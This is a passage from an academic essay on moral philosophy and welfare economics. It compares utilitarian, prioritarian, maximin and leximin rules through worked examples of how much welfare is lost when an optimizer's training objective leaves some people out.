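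MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell's online textbook also has a chapter on the *separateness of persons*, which offers several replies. One is that the people who benefit are separate individuals too, each with only one life. Another is that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts that some people will lose out without compensation. This is convincing when the gains go to people who badly need them, but much less so when 99 comfortable people each gain 1%.

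T. M. Scanlon's best-known case has the same structure. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and sparing him an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football broadcast. Most people think we should help Jones, however many viewers there are. The chapter suggests that this intuition may be unreliable, since people are bad at grasping large numbers, and cites Parfit's argument that small benefits can add up. Suppose that in a community of just over a million people, we can give either one person an extra year of life or everyone else an extra minute. If we make this choice once for each person, always picking the year gives everyone one more year, while always picking the minutes gives everyone about two.

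Parfit's argument works because everyone takes a turn. If each of the 100 people in the linear example were omitted once, each would lose 0.99 once and gain 0.01 99 times, so nobody would be worse off overall. An objective that always omits the same person gives that person the loss and none of the gains. The chapter argues that each choice has the same value whether or not anyone repeats it, so the best choice in the series is also the best choice in a single case. That may be right about the amount of benefit, but the objection was about who receives it.

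### Diminishing returns and the utility monster

Utilitarians also reply that their theory already favours the badly off, because resources do more for people who have less. Venkatesh (2025), in *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism*, imagines giving an extra $500 to different people. Jeff Bezos wouldn't notice it, and a professor might spend it on a better hotel. The same $500 would roughly double the annual income of a factory worker in Bangladesh, who could use it to send another child to school or pay off a medical debt. Studies of income, self-reported well-being and health generally find diminishing returns too.

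*The Equality Objection* uses diminishing returns to make inequality of welfare seem less objectionable. It translates a choice between welfare of 45 for everyone and an even split between 80 and 20 into incomes. Under the equal option, everyone gets $13,500. Under the unequal option, half get $50,000 and half get $10,000, which the paper suggests no longer looks obviously wrong. But the $13,500 figure depends on how fast returns diminish. If welfare were logarithmic in income, everyone would get about $19,600 under the equal option, and the unequal option would look worse.

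Diminishing returns increase the utilitarian loss from omitting people, as the table of losses illustrates, but they affect the optimizer's choices only through the people its objective includes. If the objective omits the factory worker, the worker's medical debt gives the optimizer no reason to send the $500. Venkatesh concedes that the reply from diminishing returns also fails when total well-being is fixed, as it is in the linear example.

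It also assumes that people are about equally good at turning resources into welfare. The economist Francis Edgeworth thought they weren't, and used this to defend the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. Venkatesh argues that the evidence undermines Edgeworth's claim. In 1974, Nozick took the possibility to its extreme with the utility monster, which gets far more welfare from resources than anyone else. *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* (Ghatanathoah, 2012) describes the monster as having no diminishing returns.

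Suppose that nine people and a monster share 100 units of resources. A person with r units has welfare log(1 + r), so an extra unit never adds more than 1 to a person's welfare, while every unit adds 2 to the monster's. The sum is highest, at 200, when the monster gets all 100 units, which leaves the nine people with zero welfare even though the objective gives each of them full weight.

If the objective omits the monster instead, the nine people divide the 100 units among themselves and reach a total of 22.4. Leaving out one individual in ten therefore loses 89% of the total. This loss is within the limit, because the monster would have had all of the welfare, but it is almost nine times the monster's share of the population.

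## How much is lost under prioritarian functions

A prioritarian would judge the case of the utility monster differently. If the evaluating function adds up the square roots of welfare, leaving the monster out (an equally distributed equivalent of 2.02) is slightly better than letting it take everything (2.00). The best division under this rule gives the monster about two thirds of the resources and has an equivalent of 5.2, so leaving the monster out still loses 61%, compared with 89% under the sum. The concave function gives less weight to the monster's loss because the monster had so much to begin with. It gives more weight to the losses of people who end up close to zero, so the percentage lost by leaving them out can be many times their share of the population.

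### Solving the running example

In the population of 100, one omitted person falls from 1 to b = 0.01. If the others stay at 1, the average value of g is (1 − p)g(1) + p g(b). For the power functions, where g(w) is w^(1−γ)/(1−γ) or, at γ = 1, log w, setting g(e) equal to this average gives the equivalent, e:

- for γ ≠ 1, e = [(1 − p) + p × b^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ));
- for γ = 1, e = b^p.

The table gives the results for p = 0.01. In the third column, the other 99 people divide what the omitted person loses, as in the linear example. The last column shows the limit as the floor goes to zero.

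| γ | Floor 0.01, others stay at 1 | Floor 0.01, others rise to 1.01 | Floor near zero, others stay at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian sum) | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.980 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 0.955 | 0.964 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

The same event reduces welfare by 1% under the sum, by almost half at γ = 2 and by 90% at γ = 3. The others' gains cancel the loss under the sum, but at γ = 2 they recover only about a quarter of a percentage point of the 50 lost.

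### Why the threshold is at γ = 1

The last column follows from the formula as b goes to zero. When γ is below 1, b^(1−γ) also goes to zero, so the omitted person's term disappears and e tends to (1 − p)^(1/(1−γ)). When γ is above 1, b^(1−γ) grows without limit and e goes to zero. At γ = 1, e equals b^p, which also goes to zero. So when γ is 1 or more, e goes to zero for any omitted share above zero, even one person in a billion.

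The dividing line is at γ = 1 because of how the losses add up as the omitted person's welfare halves repeatedly towards zero. Under the logarithm (γ = 1), each halving lowers the score by the same amount, log 2, so the total loss has no limit. Under the square root (γ = 1/2), each halving lowers the score by only about 0.71 times as much as the one before, so the total loss is finite. At γ = 2, each halving lowers the score by twice as much as the one before, so the total loss again has no limit.

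Concavity alone therefore doesn't allow a tiny neglected group to decide the whole result. The square root is strictly concave and gives priority to the worse off at every level, yet omitting one person in 100 lowers the equivalent by at most 2% if the others keep what they have. An arbitrarily small group can pull the equivalent all the way down only if g is unbounded below at the floor. The omitted people's contribution is at most p times a fixed amount if g(b) approaches a finite value, so it shrinks with p, but it has no limit for any positive p if g(b) goes to minus infinity.

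The threshold at γ = 1 makes less difference for floors that a person could actually reach. With one person in 100 at a millionth of everyone else's welfare, the equivalent is 0.93 for γ = 0.9, 0.87 for γ = 1 and 0.75 for γ = 1.1. Under the logarithm, the omitted person would have to fall to about 10^−30 before the equivalent dropped to a half, but a floor of about 0.001 would be enough if the objective omitted 10 people in 100. The loss can also be large in the limit when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99 the equivalent's limit is 0.37, although it gets close to that only at absurdly low floors.

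### When the omitted outweigh everyone else

For γ above 1, every term in the score is negative and rises towards zero as a person becomes better off. With the others at 1, the omitted group contributes more to the total than everyone else combined when p × b^(1−γ) is greater than 1 − p. Rearranging gives the condition for dominance:

b < (p/(1 − p))^(1/(γ−1)).

When p is 1%, the floor must be below about 0.010 for γ = 2 and about 0.10 for γ = 3. When p is 0.1%, the corresponding levels are 0.001 and 0.03.

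Comparing contributions to a score can mislead, because adding a constant to g changes them without changing how the rule ranks outcomes. But the condition also implies something that doesn't depend on the constant, which is that below that floor, a 1% improvement in the omitted group's welfare counts for more than a 1% improvement for all the others. In the running example with γ = 2, a 1% improvement for the omitted person counts 100 times as much as one for anyone else, so it only just outweighs a 1% improvement for all 99 others.

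There is also a limit to how much the others' gains can improve the outcome. Since no one's term can rise above zero, e stays below b × p^(−1/(γ−1)) however well off the others become. For one person in 100 at 0.01, this limit is 1 when γ = 2, so even if the other 99 people became infinitely well off, the outcome would be no better than the original, in which everyone had 1. When γ = 3, the limit is 0.1.

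These conclusions depend on the floor as well as on γ. With the floor fixed at 0.01 and γ = 3, omitting one person in 10,000 reduces the equivalent by 29%, but omitting one in a million reduces it by only 0.5%. A very small group continues to dominate the equivalent only if its members can fall below that floor.

Giving priority to the worse off can also make an omission look less serious. Suppose that a complete objective would leave one person in 100 at 9 and everyone else at 1, and that omitting that person lowers them to 1. The loss is 7.4% under the sum, 3.9% under the square root, 2.2% under the logarithm and 0.9% at γ = 2. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) compares utilitarian and prioritarian estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the harm from an extra unit of emissions. The prioritarian estimate is similarly lower if future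 generations will be better off than the present one, because harm to them counts for less. People who don't exist yet are easy to leave out of an objective, and a prioritarian function magnifies the loss from doing so only if their lives turn out worse than those of the people the objective includes.

### The Nash product and the exponential form

The case γ = 1 ranks outcomes in the same way as the Nash product from bargaining theory, w_1 × w_2 × … × w_N, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The equivalent is the geometric mean of people's welfare levels. The product is zero if any person is at zero, which gives everyone a kind of veto, but the veto is weak until someone is extremely close to zero, as the equivalent of 0.955 in the running example shows.

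The Nash product has an advantage over the rest of the family because it does not require a common unit of welfare, although each person's scale still needs a meaningful zero. Multiplying all of Ann's welfare numbers by 10 multiplies every outcome's score by 10, so the ranking stays the same. Under the sum, the same change would give Ann ten times as much influence.

The Kolm-Pollak functions avoid the need for a zero. They use g(w) = −exp(−λw), where λ is a positive number that determines how quickly priority declines as people become better off. These functions are finite at zero and work for negative welfare too. In the running example the equivalent is

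−(1/λ) × log[(1 − p) exp(−λ) + p exp(−λb)].

With λ = 1 and a floor of zero, the Kolm-Pollak equivalent is 0.98, about the same as under the square root. With λ = 10 it is 0.46, so a function that is finite at the floor can still produce a very large loss if it is steep enough. At λ = 10, a small gain to someone at zero counts about 22,000 times as much as the same gain to someone at 1, and however much the other 99 people gain, the equivalent cannot rise above 0.4605. The loss does shrink as the omitted group gets smaller. If only one person in a million is at zero, the equivalent with λ = 10 is 0.998, whereas under the power functions with γ of 1 or more it is still zero.

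The exponential form keeps magnifying the loss below zero. If one person in 100 falls to −1 and the other 99 stay at 1, the equivalent is 0.94 with λ = 1 and −0.54 with λ = 10. With λ = 10, this population is as bad as one in which everybody's life is well below neutral.

Adler rejects the Kolm-Pollak form because its rankings can change when everyone's welfare is multiplied by the same number. With λ = 1, two people at 0.4 rank above one at 0 and one at 1, but dividing all the numbers by ten makes the unequal pair rank higher. Adler and Treich argue that two scales that agree about levels, differences and ratios contain the same information about people's lives, so if a rule ranks outcomes differently on the two scales, the change in ranking doesn't reflect anything about those lives.

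Nebel replies that this argument confuses changing the unit with changing people's lives. If λ is a quantity "per unit of welfare", it changes along with the unit, and the ranking stays the same. He compares it with trees that double in height every year. Ann grows one tree for one year and another for two, while Bob grows two trees for a year and nine months each. Bob's trees are taller on average, but if every tree grew for twelve times as long, Ann's would be. This reversal doesn't show that there is one correct unit of time, because multiplying a growing period by twelve is different from measuring it in months.

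A prioritarian who wants to include lives below zero also has a formal reason to give up Adler's condition. For some negative level −v, one person at 1 and another at −v are exactly as good as two people at 0, so g(1) + g(−v) = 2g(0). If doubling everyone's welfare never changes a ranking, then g(2) + g(−2v) = 2g(0) as well. But strict concavity requires that g(2) + g(0) < 2g(1) and g(−2v) + g(0) < 2g(−v). Adding these inequalities gives g(2) + g(−2v) < 2g(0), which contradicts the second equation. Nebel gives a version of this proof in terms of transfers between four people. I find it the strongest argument for the exponential form in this setting, where an optimizer may well push people below zero.

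### The case for priority

The power family is usually named after Atkinson, whose 1970 paper *On the measurement of inequality* was about income. He objected that conventional measures such as the Gini coefficient contain unstated value judgements, and he treated comparing income distributions as formally the same problem as comparing risky prospects. If two distributions have the same mean and their Lorenz curves (which plot the share of income going to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on) don't cross, every concave function ranks them the same way. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the function, and one has to specify how much inequality matters. Atkinson's index does this with an explicit parameter, γ in the notation used here. The index equals the proportional gap between the mean and the equally distributed equivalent. In the running example with γ = 2, the mean is 0.990, the equivalent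 is 0.503 and the index is 0.49, so nearly all of the loss comes from the unequal distribution of welfare rather than the fall in the total. When Atkinson applied the index to international data, the ranking of countries changed considerably with the parameter.

Atkinson's argument shows that one must choose a degree of priority, but it doesn't explain why that degree should be above zero. Parfit (1995) offers a reason in *Equality or Priority?*, the published text of the 1991 lecture. An extra unit of welfare matters less, morally, the better off the person is, just as an extra unit of resources usually does less for someone who already has many. The claim about resources is an empirical generalization with exceptions, such as the utility monster, while the claim about welfare is a moral one and has no exceptions.

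Parfit distinguishes this view from a belief in equality. People at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and would even if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, benefits to badly off people matter more because of how badly off they are, whether or not anyone else is doing better. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that a disaster that brought the other 99 people down to 0.01 as well would make the outcome better in one respect. A prioritarian can deny this. Prioritarianism also applies to people who have no connection with each other, so an omitted person's claim is no weaker if they live in a distant country or another century.

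The economist Dasgupta dismissed the priority principle as ad hoc. Adler and Treich answer with the Pigou-Dalton principle, according to which moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one makes things better if no welfare is lost, the first person doesn't end up below the second, and nobody else is affected. Suppose someone at 10 gives 3 units to someone at 2, leaving them at 7 and 5. A utilitarian would be indifferent to this transfer. The first person has a claim to the original distribution and the second to the new one, and each has 3 units at stake. Adler and Treich conclude that the second person's claim is stronger because that person is worse off.

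A rule can satisfy Pigou-Dalton without a concave function, for example by multiplying each person's welfare by a weight that depends on their rank, with the largest weight for whoever is worst off. If the weights run from 100 for the worst-off person down to 1 for the best-off, the equivalent in the running example is 0.98, and the loss cannot grow much even if the floor is zero. However, people whom a decision doesn't affect can change which option the rule favors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three people and weights of 3, 2 and 1. Able and Baker could have 50 and 100, or 54 and 90. The second option is better if Rick, whom the choice doesn't affect, is at 70, but the first is better if he is at 10. Rick might have lived in ancient Egypt, and it seems odd that a decision made today should depend on research into how well he lived.

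A prioritarian function avoids this because it adds up a separate term for each person. Adler and Treich show that Pigou-Dalton, together with impartiality, the Pareto principle, continuity and the independence from unaffected people that the rank-based rule lacks, leads to a sum of g(w_i) with g concave. Adler's condition on units then narrows the choice to the power family, but every γ above zero satisfies all of these conditions. The case for priority is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular amount of it, and the amount determines whether the loss from omitting one person in 100 is 2% or nearly total.

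### Infinite priority at zero

Under any power function with γ above zero, the value of a small gain to someone at level w is proportional to w^(−γ), which grows without limit as w approaches zero. Adler and Treich call zero the point of absolute priority. Critics can fairly call the result absurd. At γ = 2, for example, raising one person from a millionth of a unit to two millionths is worth as much as doubling the welfare of a million people who are at 1. At γ = 3, even unlimited gains to 9,999 people at 1 would not make up for one person's fall from 1 to 0.01, whereas Parfit thought that enough benefits to better-off people could outweigh a benefit to someone worse off.

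The objection has much less force when γ is below 1. The marginal value of a gain still becomes infinite at zero, but the value of a whole rise from zero to some higher level is finite. Under the square root, moving from one millionth to two millionths is worth a thousandth as much as moving from 1 to 2, while under the logarithm the two moves are worth the same. So the total loss can be very modest even when priority at the margin is infinite, and the seemingly absurd results arise mostly when γ is above 1.

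The objection also arises under risk. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved that a small chance of consumption near zero can outweigh everything else in an analysis of climate policy, a result he called a dismal theorem. A utilitarian can avoid this by using a welfare function that gives an extra unit of consumption a finite value at zero consumption. Adler and Treich suggest that the problem may be harder for prioritarians to avoid, because the power functions again give infinite weight to whatever level they treat as zero.

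One reply is to stop the weight from rising below some threshold. With γ = 2, for example, the weight could stay constant below 0.1, at the level where a small gain counts 100 times as much as it does at 1. The equivalent in the running example is then 0.85 instead of 0.503, and it falls only to 0.84 if the omitted person reaches zero. But the rule no longer prefers a more equal distribution among people who are all below 0.1, whose claims seem most urgent.

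Other philosophers accept absolute priority but set it at a level that seems more reasonable, such as having one's basic needs met. Any gain to someone below that line then outweighs any gains to people above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this view would give up enormous benefits to any number of people barely above the line to prevent a slight loss to one needy person. Absolute priority at zero has the same absurd implication, but more people are likely to be near this higher threshold.

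Moving the origin can also reduce the loss. If zero is one unit lower, the people at 1 and 0.01 are at 2 and 1.01. With γ = 2 the equivalent, converted back to the old scale, is 0.98 instead of 0.503. Adler and Treich suggest putting zero at or below the worst level in any of the outcomes being compared, for instance at or below the consumption someone needs to stay alive. If zero is exactly at that floor, an optimizer that pushes an omitted person to the floor pushes them to the point of absolute priority, and with γ of 1 or more the loss is total. If zero is far below the floor, the loss may be a few percent.

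Nebel shows that if the origin depends on the available options, adding a third option that is far worse for everyone can reverse the ranking of the other two, because it moves the origin. Someone could then change a planner's decision by proposing a policy that nobody would ever choose. A fixed origin avoids this problem but needs its own justification.

The simplest reply is to keep γ below 1, which rules out infinite loss but also rules out some of the judgements that made priority attractive. Choosing the city for Nagel's two children requires a γ above about 1.9. Another of Parfit's examples is a divided world, in which two halves of humanity don't know of each other's existence. Many people would rather have everyone at 140 than half at 100 and half at 200, but a power function ranks the equal outcome higher only if γ is above about 1.17. Anyone who makes these judgements and accepts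 the power family is therefore committed to a γ above 1. With γ = 1.9, the loss from omitting one person in the running example is 42%. Parfit warns that his figures suggest more precision than there is, and he doesn't say what zero on his scale represents, so these examples show a tension between the judgements but don't measure γ.

### How inequality-averse people are

γ determines how much welfare can be lost in a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one before the transfer stops being worthwhile. If one person is K times as well off as another, a small gain to the worse-off person counts K^γ times as much as the same gain to the better-off person. When the better-off person is four times as well off, a small transfer is therefore worthwhile if the worse-off person receives at least half of it for γ = 0.5, a quarter for γ = 1 and a sixteenth for γ = 2. Someone who would accept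 losing more than three quarters of this transfer has a γ above 1, at least for this comparison.

Experiments can also ask people to choose between whole distributions. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked participants in the United States which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three equally large groups. The proposals reduced waiting times, travel times or the cost of a medical visit, or added years of life. In one scenario, the first proposal cut the cost of a visit by $51 for one group and $1 for each of the other two. The second cut it by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, and the third cut it by $51 for everyone. The second proposal has the largest sum, $203 against $153 for the third, but the third has the largest Nash product.

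The researchers generated 19,657 scenarios with outcomes of 1, 51 or 101 and found 162 in which the two rules disagreed. They tested 18 of these in four different contexts, with three participants answering each version. Each condition had 102 participants and 216 responses. Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts, including a bar chart in which the option with the highest sum had the largest area.

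| Condition | Chose the Nash product's option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| Numbers only | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |

Participants preferred the product most strongly when they saw a chart that should, if anything, have favoured the sum, so the preference is harder to dismiss as an effect of presentation. The results without charts are less reliable. When both rules recommended the same proposal, participants without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 responses (42%), compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Participants with charts did much better, so many of those without them may have struggled with the numbers.

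Moore and colleagues also found that participants preferred the outcomes of maximizing the product to those of maximizing the minimum, and to those of maximizing the sum minus a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty. They review earlier experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues, in which people preferred maximizing the sum to maximizing the minimum. These results suggest that most people give some priority to the worse off, but not absolute priority.

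These results don't show that people's γ is close to 1. In the scenario about medical costs, every power function with γ above about 0.47 favours the equal proposal. A participant who chose it could therefore hold a view on which omitting 1% of people loses at most 2% of welfare, or one on which it can lose all of it. The outcomes were also measured in dollars, minutes, days and years rather than welfare. Someone might choose $51 for everyone because the first $51 does more good than the next $50, which is a reason a utilitarian could accept. Asking for the "best compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for something every group could agree to.

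The researchers kept every outcome at 1 or more because the product works poorly with smaller numbers. A group that received 1 got a very small improvement, which does not mean it was left with almost nothing. We therefore learn little from the experiments about how much weight people would give to someone near zero, where the power functions differ most.

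## How much is lost under maximin

Under maximin, the equally distributed equivalent is the lowest welfare level, so an omitted person who falls below everyone else determines it alone. In the population of 100, omitting one person lowers it from 1 to 0.01, a loss of 99%. The table shows the equivalents when the training objective omits more people, each of whom falls to 0.01 while the rest stay at 1.

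| People omitted | Utilitarian sum | Square root | γ = 2 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.503 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.828 | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.505 | 0.303 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The last column would be the same if the objective omitted just one person in eight billion, and it does not depend on how much the others gain.

Preventing such a loss can take very little from everyone else. When nine people and the utility monster share 100 units, an objective that omits the monster leaves it with zero welfare, so the maximin score is zero. The best division under maximin gives the monster only 1.24 units, which gives all ten a welfare of 2.48. The nine would each have 2.49 if the monster were omitted, so including it lowers their welfare by less than half a percent.

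Omitting someone can also leave the maximin score unchanged. If everyone else has 1 and the omitted person gets 1 instead of 9, the minimum is still 1. The score also stays the same if someone else is already worse off than the omitted person becomes. Suppose one of the 100 has an untreatable illness that leaves them at 0.005 under any objective. An optimizer could then push any number of omitted people down to 0.01 without changing the score.

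### Maximin as a limit

The formula for the equivalent shows why the power family approaches maximin as γ grows. Let m be the worst-off person's level. For γ above 1, taking m out of every term gives

e = m × [average of (m/w_i)^(γ−1)]^(−1/(γ−1)).

Each ratio m/w_i is at most 1, and it equals 1 for the worst-off person, so the average lies between 1/N and 1. The equivalent e therefore lies between m and m × N^(1/(γ−1)). As γ grows, N^(1/(γ−1)) approaches 1, so e approaches m.

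In the running example, the equivalent is 0.032 at γ = 5, 0.017 at γ = 10 and 0.011 at γ = 50. When the omitted share is smaller, it takes a higher γ to produce the same loss. If one person in a million falls to 0.01, the loss reaches 50% only at about γ = 4.5, whereas under maximin it is 99%. With the floor fixed above zero, the number of people omitted affects the loss at every finite γ, but not in the limit.

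The exponential functions have the same limit as λ grows. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, uses them to build a family of training objectives for predictive models, treating a model's error on each person as the harm to that person. The objectives range from minimizing the average error to minimizing the largest individual error. For N people, the objective differs from the largest error by at most log(N)/λ.

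### Leximin

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, first compares the worst-off people in two outcomes. If they are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) describes this as making a dictator of the lowest rank at which the outcomes differ. Strictly, the power functions' rankings approach leximin rather than maximin as γ rises, because when two outcomes have the same minimum, the matching terms cancel and the next-lowest level decides at a high enough γ.

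Maximin ignores how many people are badly off, and leximin partly solves this problem. Leximin ranks an outcome with one person at 0.01 and 99 at 1 above one with two people at 0.01 and 98 at 1, because the second worst-off person is at 1 in the first outcome and 0.01 in the second. But the number of badly off people matters only when the worst-off person is at the same level in both outcomes. An outcome with all 100 people at 0.011 still ranks above one with a single person at 0.01 and the other 99 at 1.

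This is a failure of continuity, the condition that sufficiently small changes in welfare should not reverse a strict ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leximin satisfies Pigou-Dalton and is independent of unaffected people, so continuity separates it from the prioritarian functions. As a result, leximin has no equally distributed equivalent. If two people are at 1 and 9, having both at 1 is worse and having both at any higher level is better, so no equal level is exactly as good. Leximin can rank omissions, but it gives no figure for the loss from each one.

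### Groups and individuals

Much work on algorithmic fairness applies maximin to the average results of groups. Rigobon describes this version as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. Because it averages within each group, it can miss a severe loss to one person.

Suppose the 100 people belong to ten groups of ten. Everyone in one group has 0.9 whatever the objective, and the other 90 people start at 1. If the objective omits one of those 90, that person falls to 0.01 and their group's average falls to 0.901. The lowest group average is still 0.9, so there is no loss under the group version of maximin, although the lowest individual level drops from 0.9 to 0.01.

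The individual version avoids this and doesn't require anyone to label the groups, but Rigobon notes that individual fairness can be difficult to measure and can generalize poorly to new data. The person with the largest error may also be an outlier whom no model could predict well. Most data scientists would discard such a case as noise, but under individual maximin it determines the score. This is appropriate if the outlier is a neglected person rather than a typing mistake, but the prediction error alone isn't enough to tell which.

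### What Rawls defended

Rawls's own difference principle is closer to the group version. It allows social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged, whom he defined as a class of people rather than the single worst-off individual. One definition he suggested was everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, represented by their average. Suppose that ten people in the 100 are at 0.4 on this measure and the rest are at 1. If one of the 90 falls to 0.01, the average of the lowest class drops from 0.4 to 0.36, a loss of about 9%. Rawls accepted some arbitrariness in the definition to keep the principle workable.

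The difference principle also covers much less than maximin over welfare. It applies to a society's basic structure, the main political and economic institutions that shape people's prospects from birth. It operates only once those institutions secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and no economic gain can justify giving these up. It compares people by their expected lifetime shares of primary goods, such as rights and income, and Rawls deliberately ignored how much satisfaction people get from these goods. Someone in constant pain may therefore rank no lower than a healthy neighbour with the same shares. An optimizer that made an omitted person lonely or ill could reduce their welfare to the minimum without changing their expected share of primary goods.

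Rawls asked which principles people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents, social position or aims. He thought that judging options by their worst case was usually a bad way to make decisions but made sense under three conditions: the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with intolerable outcomes. He argued that the choice behind the veil meets all three. The third condition fits well with the case of an omitted person whose floor is very low.

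Rawls later put more weight on other arguments. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". His last major defence relied on reciprocity, the idea that people who cooperate should all benefit compared with some starting point. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, notes that Rawls chose an equal division of income and wealth as that starting point. Existing holdings would be a poor choice, because past injustice affects people's bargaining power. An objective that enriches 99 people by taking from one clearly fails this test. It is less clear what reciprocity offers someone who has nothing to contribute, such as a worker replaced by machines.

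### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked maximin both as a rule for choice and as a moral principle. In his example, someone in New York can choose between a dull, badly paid job in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Since the plane might crash, they should stay in New York under maximin, however small the risk. Rawls could accept this example, having said that the rule suits only special situations.

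Harsanyi's moral examples are harder to answer. In one of them, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, the first patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while the second, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Under the difference principle, the second patient would get the drug because they are worse off. Harsanyi thought that common sense, like utilitarianism, favoured the first. More generally, he objected that the worst-off person's slightest interest would override the most important interests of everyone else.

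In the running example, suppose the only way to raise the omitted person's welfare from 0.01 to 0.02 is to lower that of each of the other 99 people from 1 to 0.03. Total welfare would fall from 99.01 to 2.99, yet both maximin and leximin rank the change as an improvement.

In a postscript, Harsanyi quotes Rawls's reply that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and isn't intended for a doctor choosing between patients. Harsanyi calls this defence "singularly inept", because his examples don't depend on scale. A health service also has to decide whether to prioritise the patients who would benefit most or the sickest, and that choice can affect hundreds of thousands of people. If different principles applied above some number of people, Rawls would need to say what the number was and why.

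Rawls had a better reply in his original book. He admitted that it would be odd if the justice of a billion-dollar gain to the rich depended on whether the poor gained or lost a penny. But he argued that such choices don't arise in a society with equal liberties and open competition, where greater rewards for the better off pay for training and effort that also help the worst off, at least up to a point. This claim about what is feasible is plausible for many tax systems, but much less so for a strong optimizer. Such an optimizer may have options that no competitive economy offers and, by Theorem 1, will trade an omitted person's welfare for someone else's at any exchange rate. Maximin over welfare therefore needs a defence for the cases that Rawls set aside.

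Harsanyi, who had used a similar device before Rawls, thought that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone, which leads them to choose the highest average utility. Suppose that omitting one person leaves that person at 0.01 and raises the other 99 to 1.02. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 expects 1.0099 and would prefer that to a certain 1. By Harsanyi's account, a person who follows maximin acts as if they were almost certain to be the one at 0.01. Rawls replied that probabilities without evidence are no basis for such a serious choice. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is moral rather than technical, because Rawls's set-up models autonomy and reciprocity while Harsanyi's models an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. On this reading, decision theory alone cannot determine whether one omitted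 person in 100 is a small risk or an unacceptable one.

The two rules also differ over saving for the future. Harsanyi points out that if technology will make later generations richer anyway, the difference principle requires the present generation to save nothing for them, since saving would transfer resources from the poor to the rich. Rawls avoided this by separately assuming that people care about their descendants. Without that assumption, nothing is lost under maximin when an objective omits future people, as long as they remain better off than the poorest people today.

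Harsanyi generally rejected maximin, but he thought it was a useful approximation in the theory of income tax, partly because it requires fewer comparisons of people's utility.

### From two people to everyone

The economist Peter Hammond's equity condition can be used to argue for leximin without a veil of ignorance. Suppose a choice between x and y affects only two people, and one is worse off than the other in both outcomes. If the worse-off person does better in x and the other does better in y, then x is better. The condition resembles Pigou-Dalton, but it allows any amount of welfare to be lost in the transfer, so moving two people from welfare levels of 1 and 100 to 2 and 3 counts as an improvement.

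D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that leximin is the only rule that satisfies a strict form of this condition, strong Pareto, impartiality and the requirement that the ranking of two outcomes depend only on people's welfare in those two outcomes. They credit the argument to Hammond. Sen gives a closely related derivation in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*.

Repeated use of the condition shows how a judgement about two people can settle a conflict between one person and many. Start with four people at 1, 10, 10 and 10:

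1. Lower the second person to 3 and raise the first to 1.3.
2. Lower the third person to 3 and raise the first to 1.6.
3. Lower the fourth person to 3 and raise the first to 2.

Each step is an improvement by Hammond's condition, so 2, 3, 3 and 3 must be better than 1, 10, 10 and 10. Ninety-nine such steps can justify lowering 99 people from 1 to 0.03 to raise one person from 0.01 to 0.02. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proves more generally that, under certain conditions, a rule that is equitable in this sense whenever a choice affects only two people is equitable in every choice.

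The proof can equally be used as an argument against the condition. Anyone who finds the 99-step result unacceptable has to reject one of the steps, most likely the claim that a gain of about 0.0001 to one person outweighs a loss of 0.97 to another. D'Aspremont and Gevers themselves call the condition "extremist" and acknowledge that it has its full force only when the worst-off person's interests conflict with everyone else's.

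They also derive leximin without assuming Hammond's condition. Suppose a planner can compare people's levels of welfare but not the sizes of their gains and losses, and unaffected people have no influence on the ranking. Strong Pareto, impartiality and the same requirement about pairs of outcomes then imply that either the worse-off person wins every two-person conflict or the better-off person does. Ruling out the second possibility leaves leximin. If the planner can instead compare gains and losses but not levels, the result is the utilitarian sum.

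This is a good justification for leximin when information is that limited. However, d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that a planner who can compare people's welfare levels would be unable to compare their gains and losses. Anyone who knows that an omitted person lost 0.99 so that 99 others could each gain 0.01 is already comparing gains and losses, and needs a reason other than limited information to disregard their sizes.

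## Why a concave training objective protects only those already inside it

The more priority an evaluating function gives to the worse off, the larger the loss when an optimizer neglects someone. A developer who accepts prioritarianism or maximin might therefore train on a concave function as well. That changes how the optimizer treats the people its objective includes, but it does nothing for anyone the objective omits.

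### Concavity in training and in evaluation

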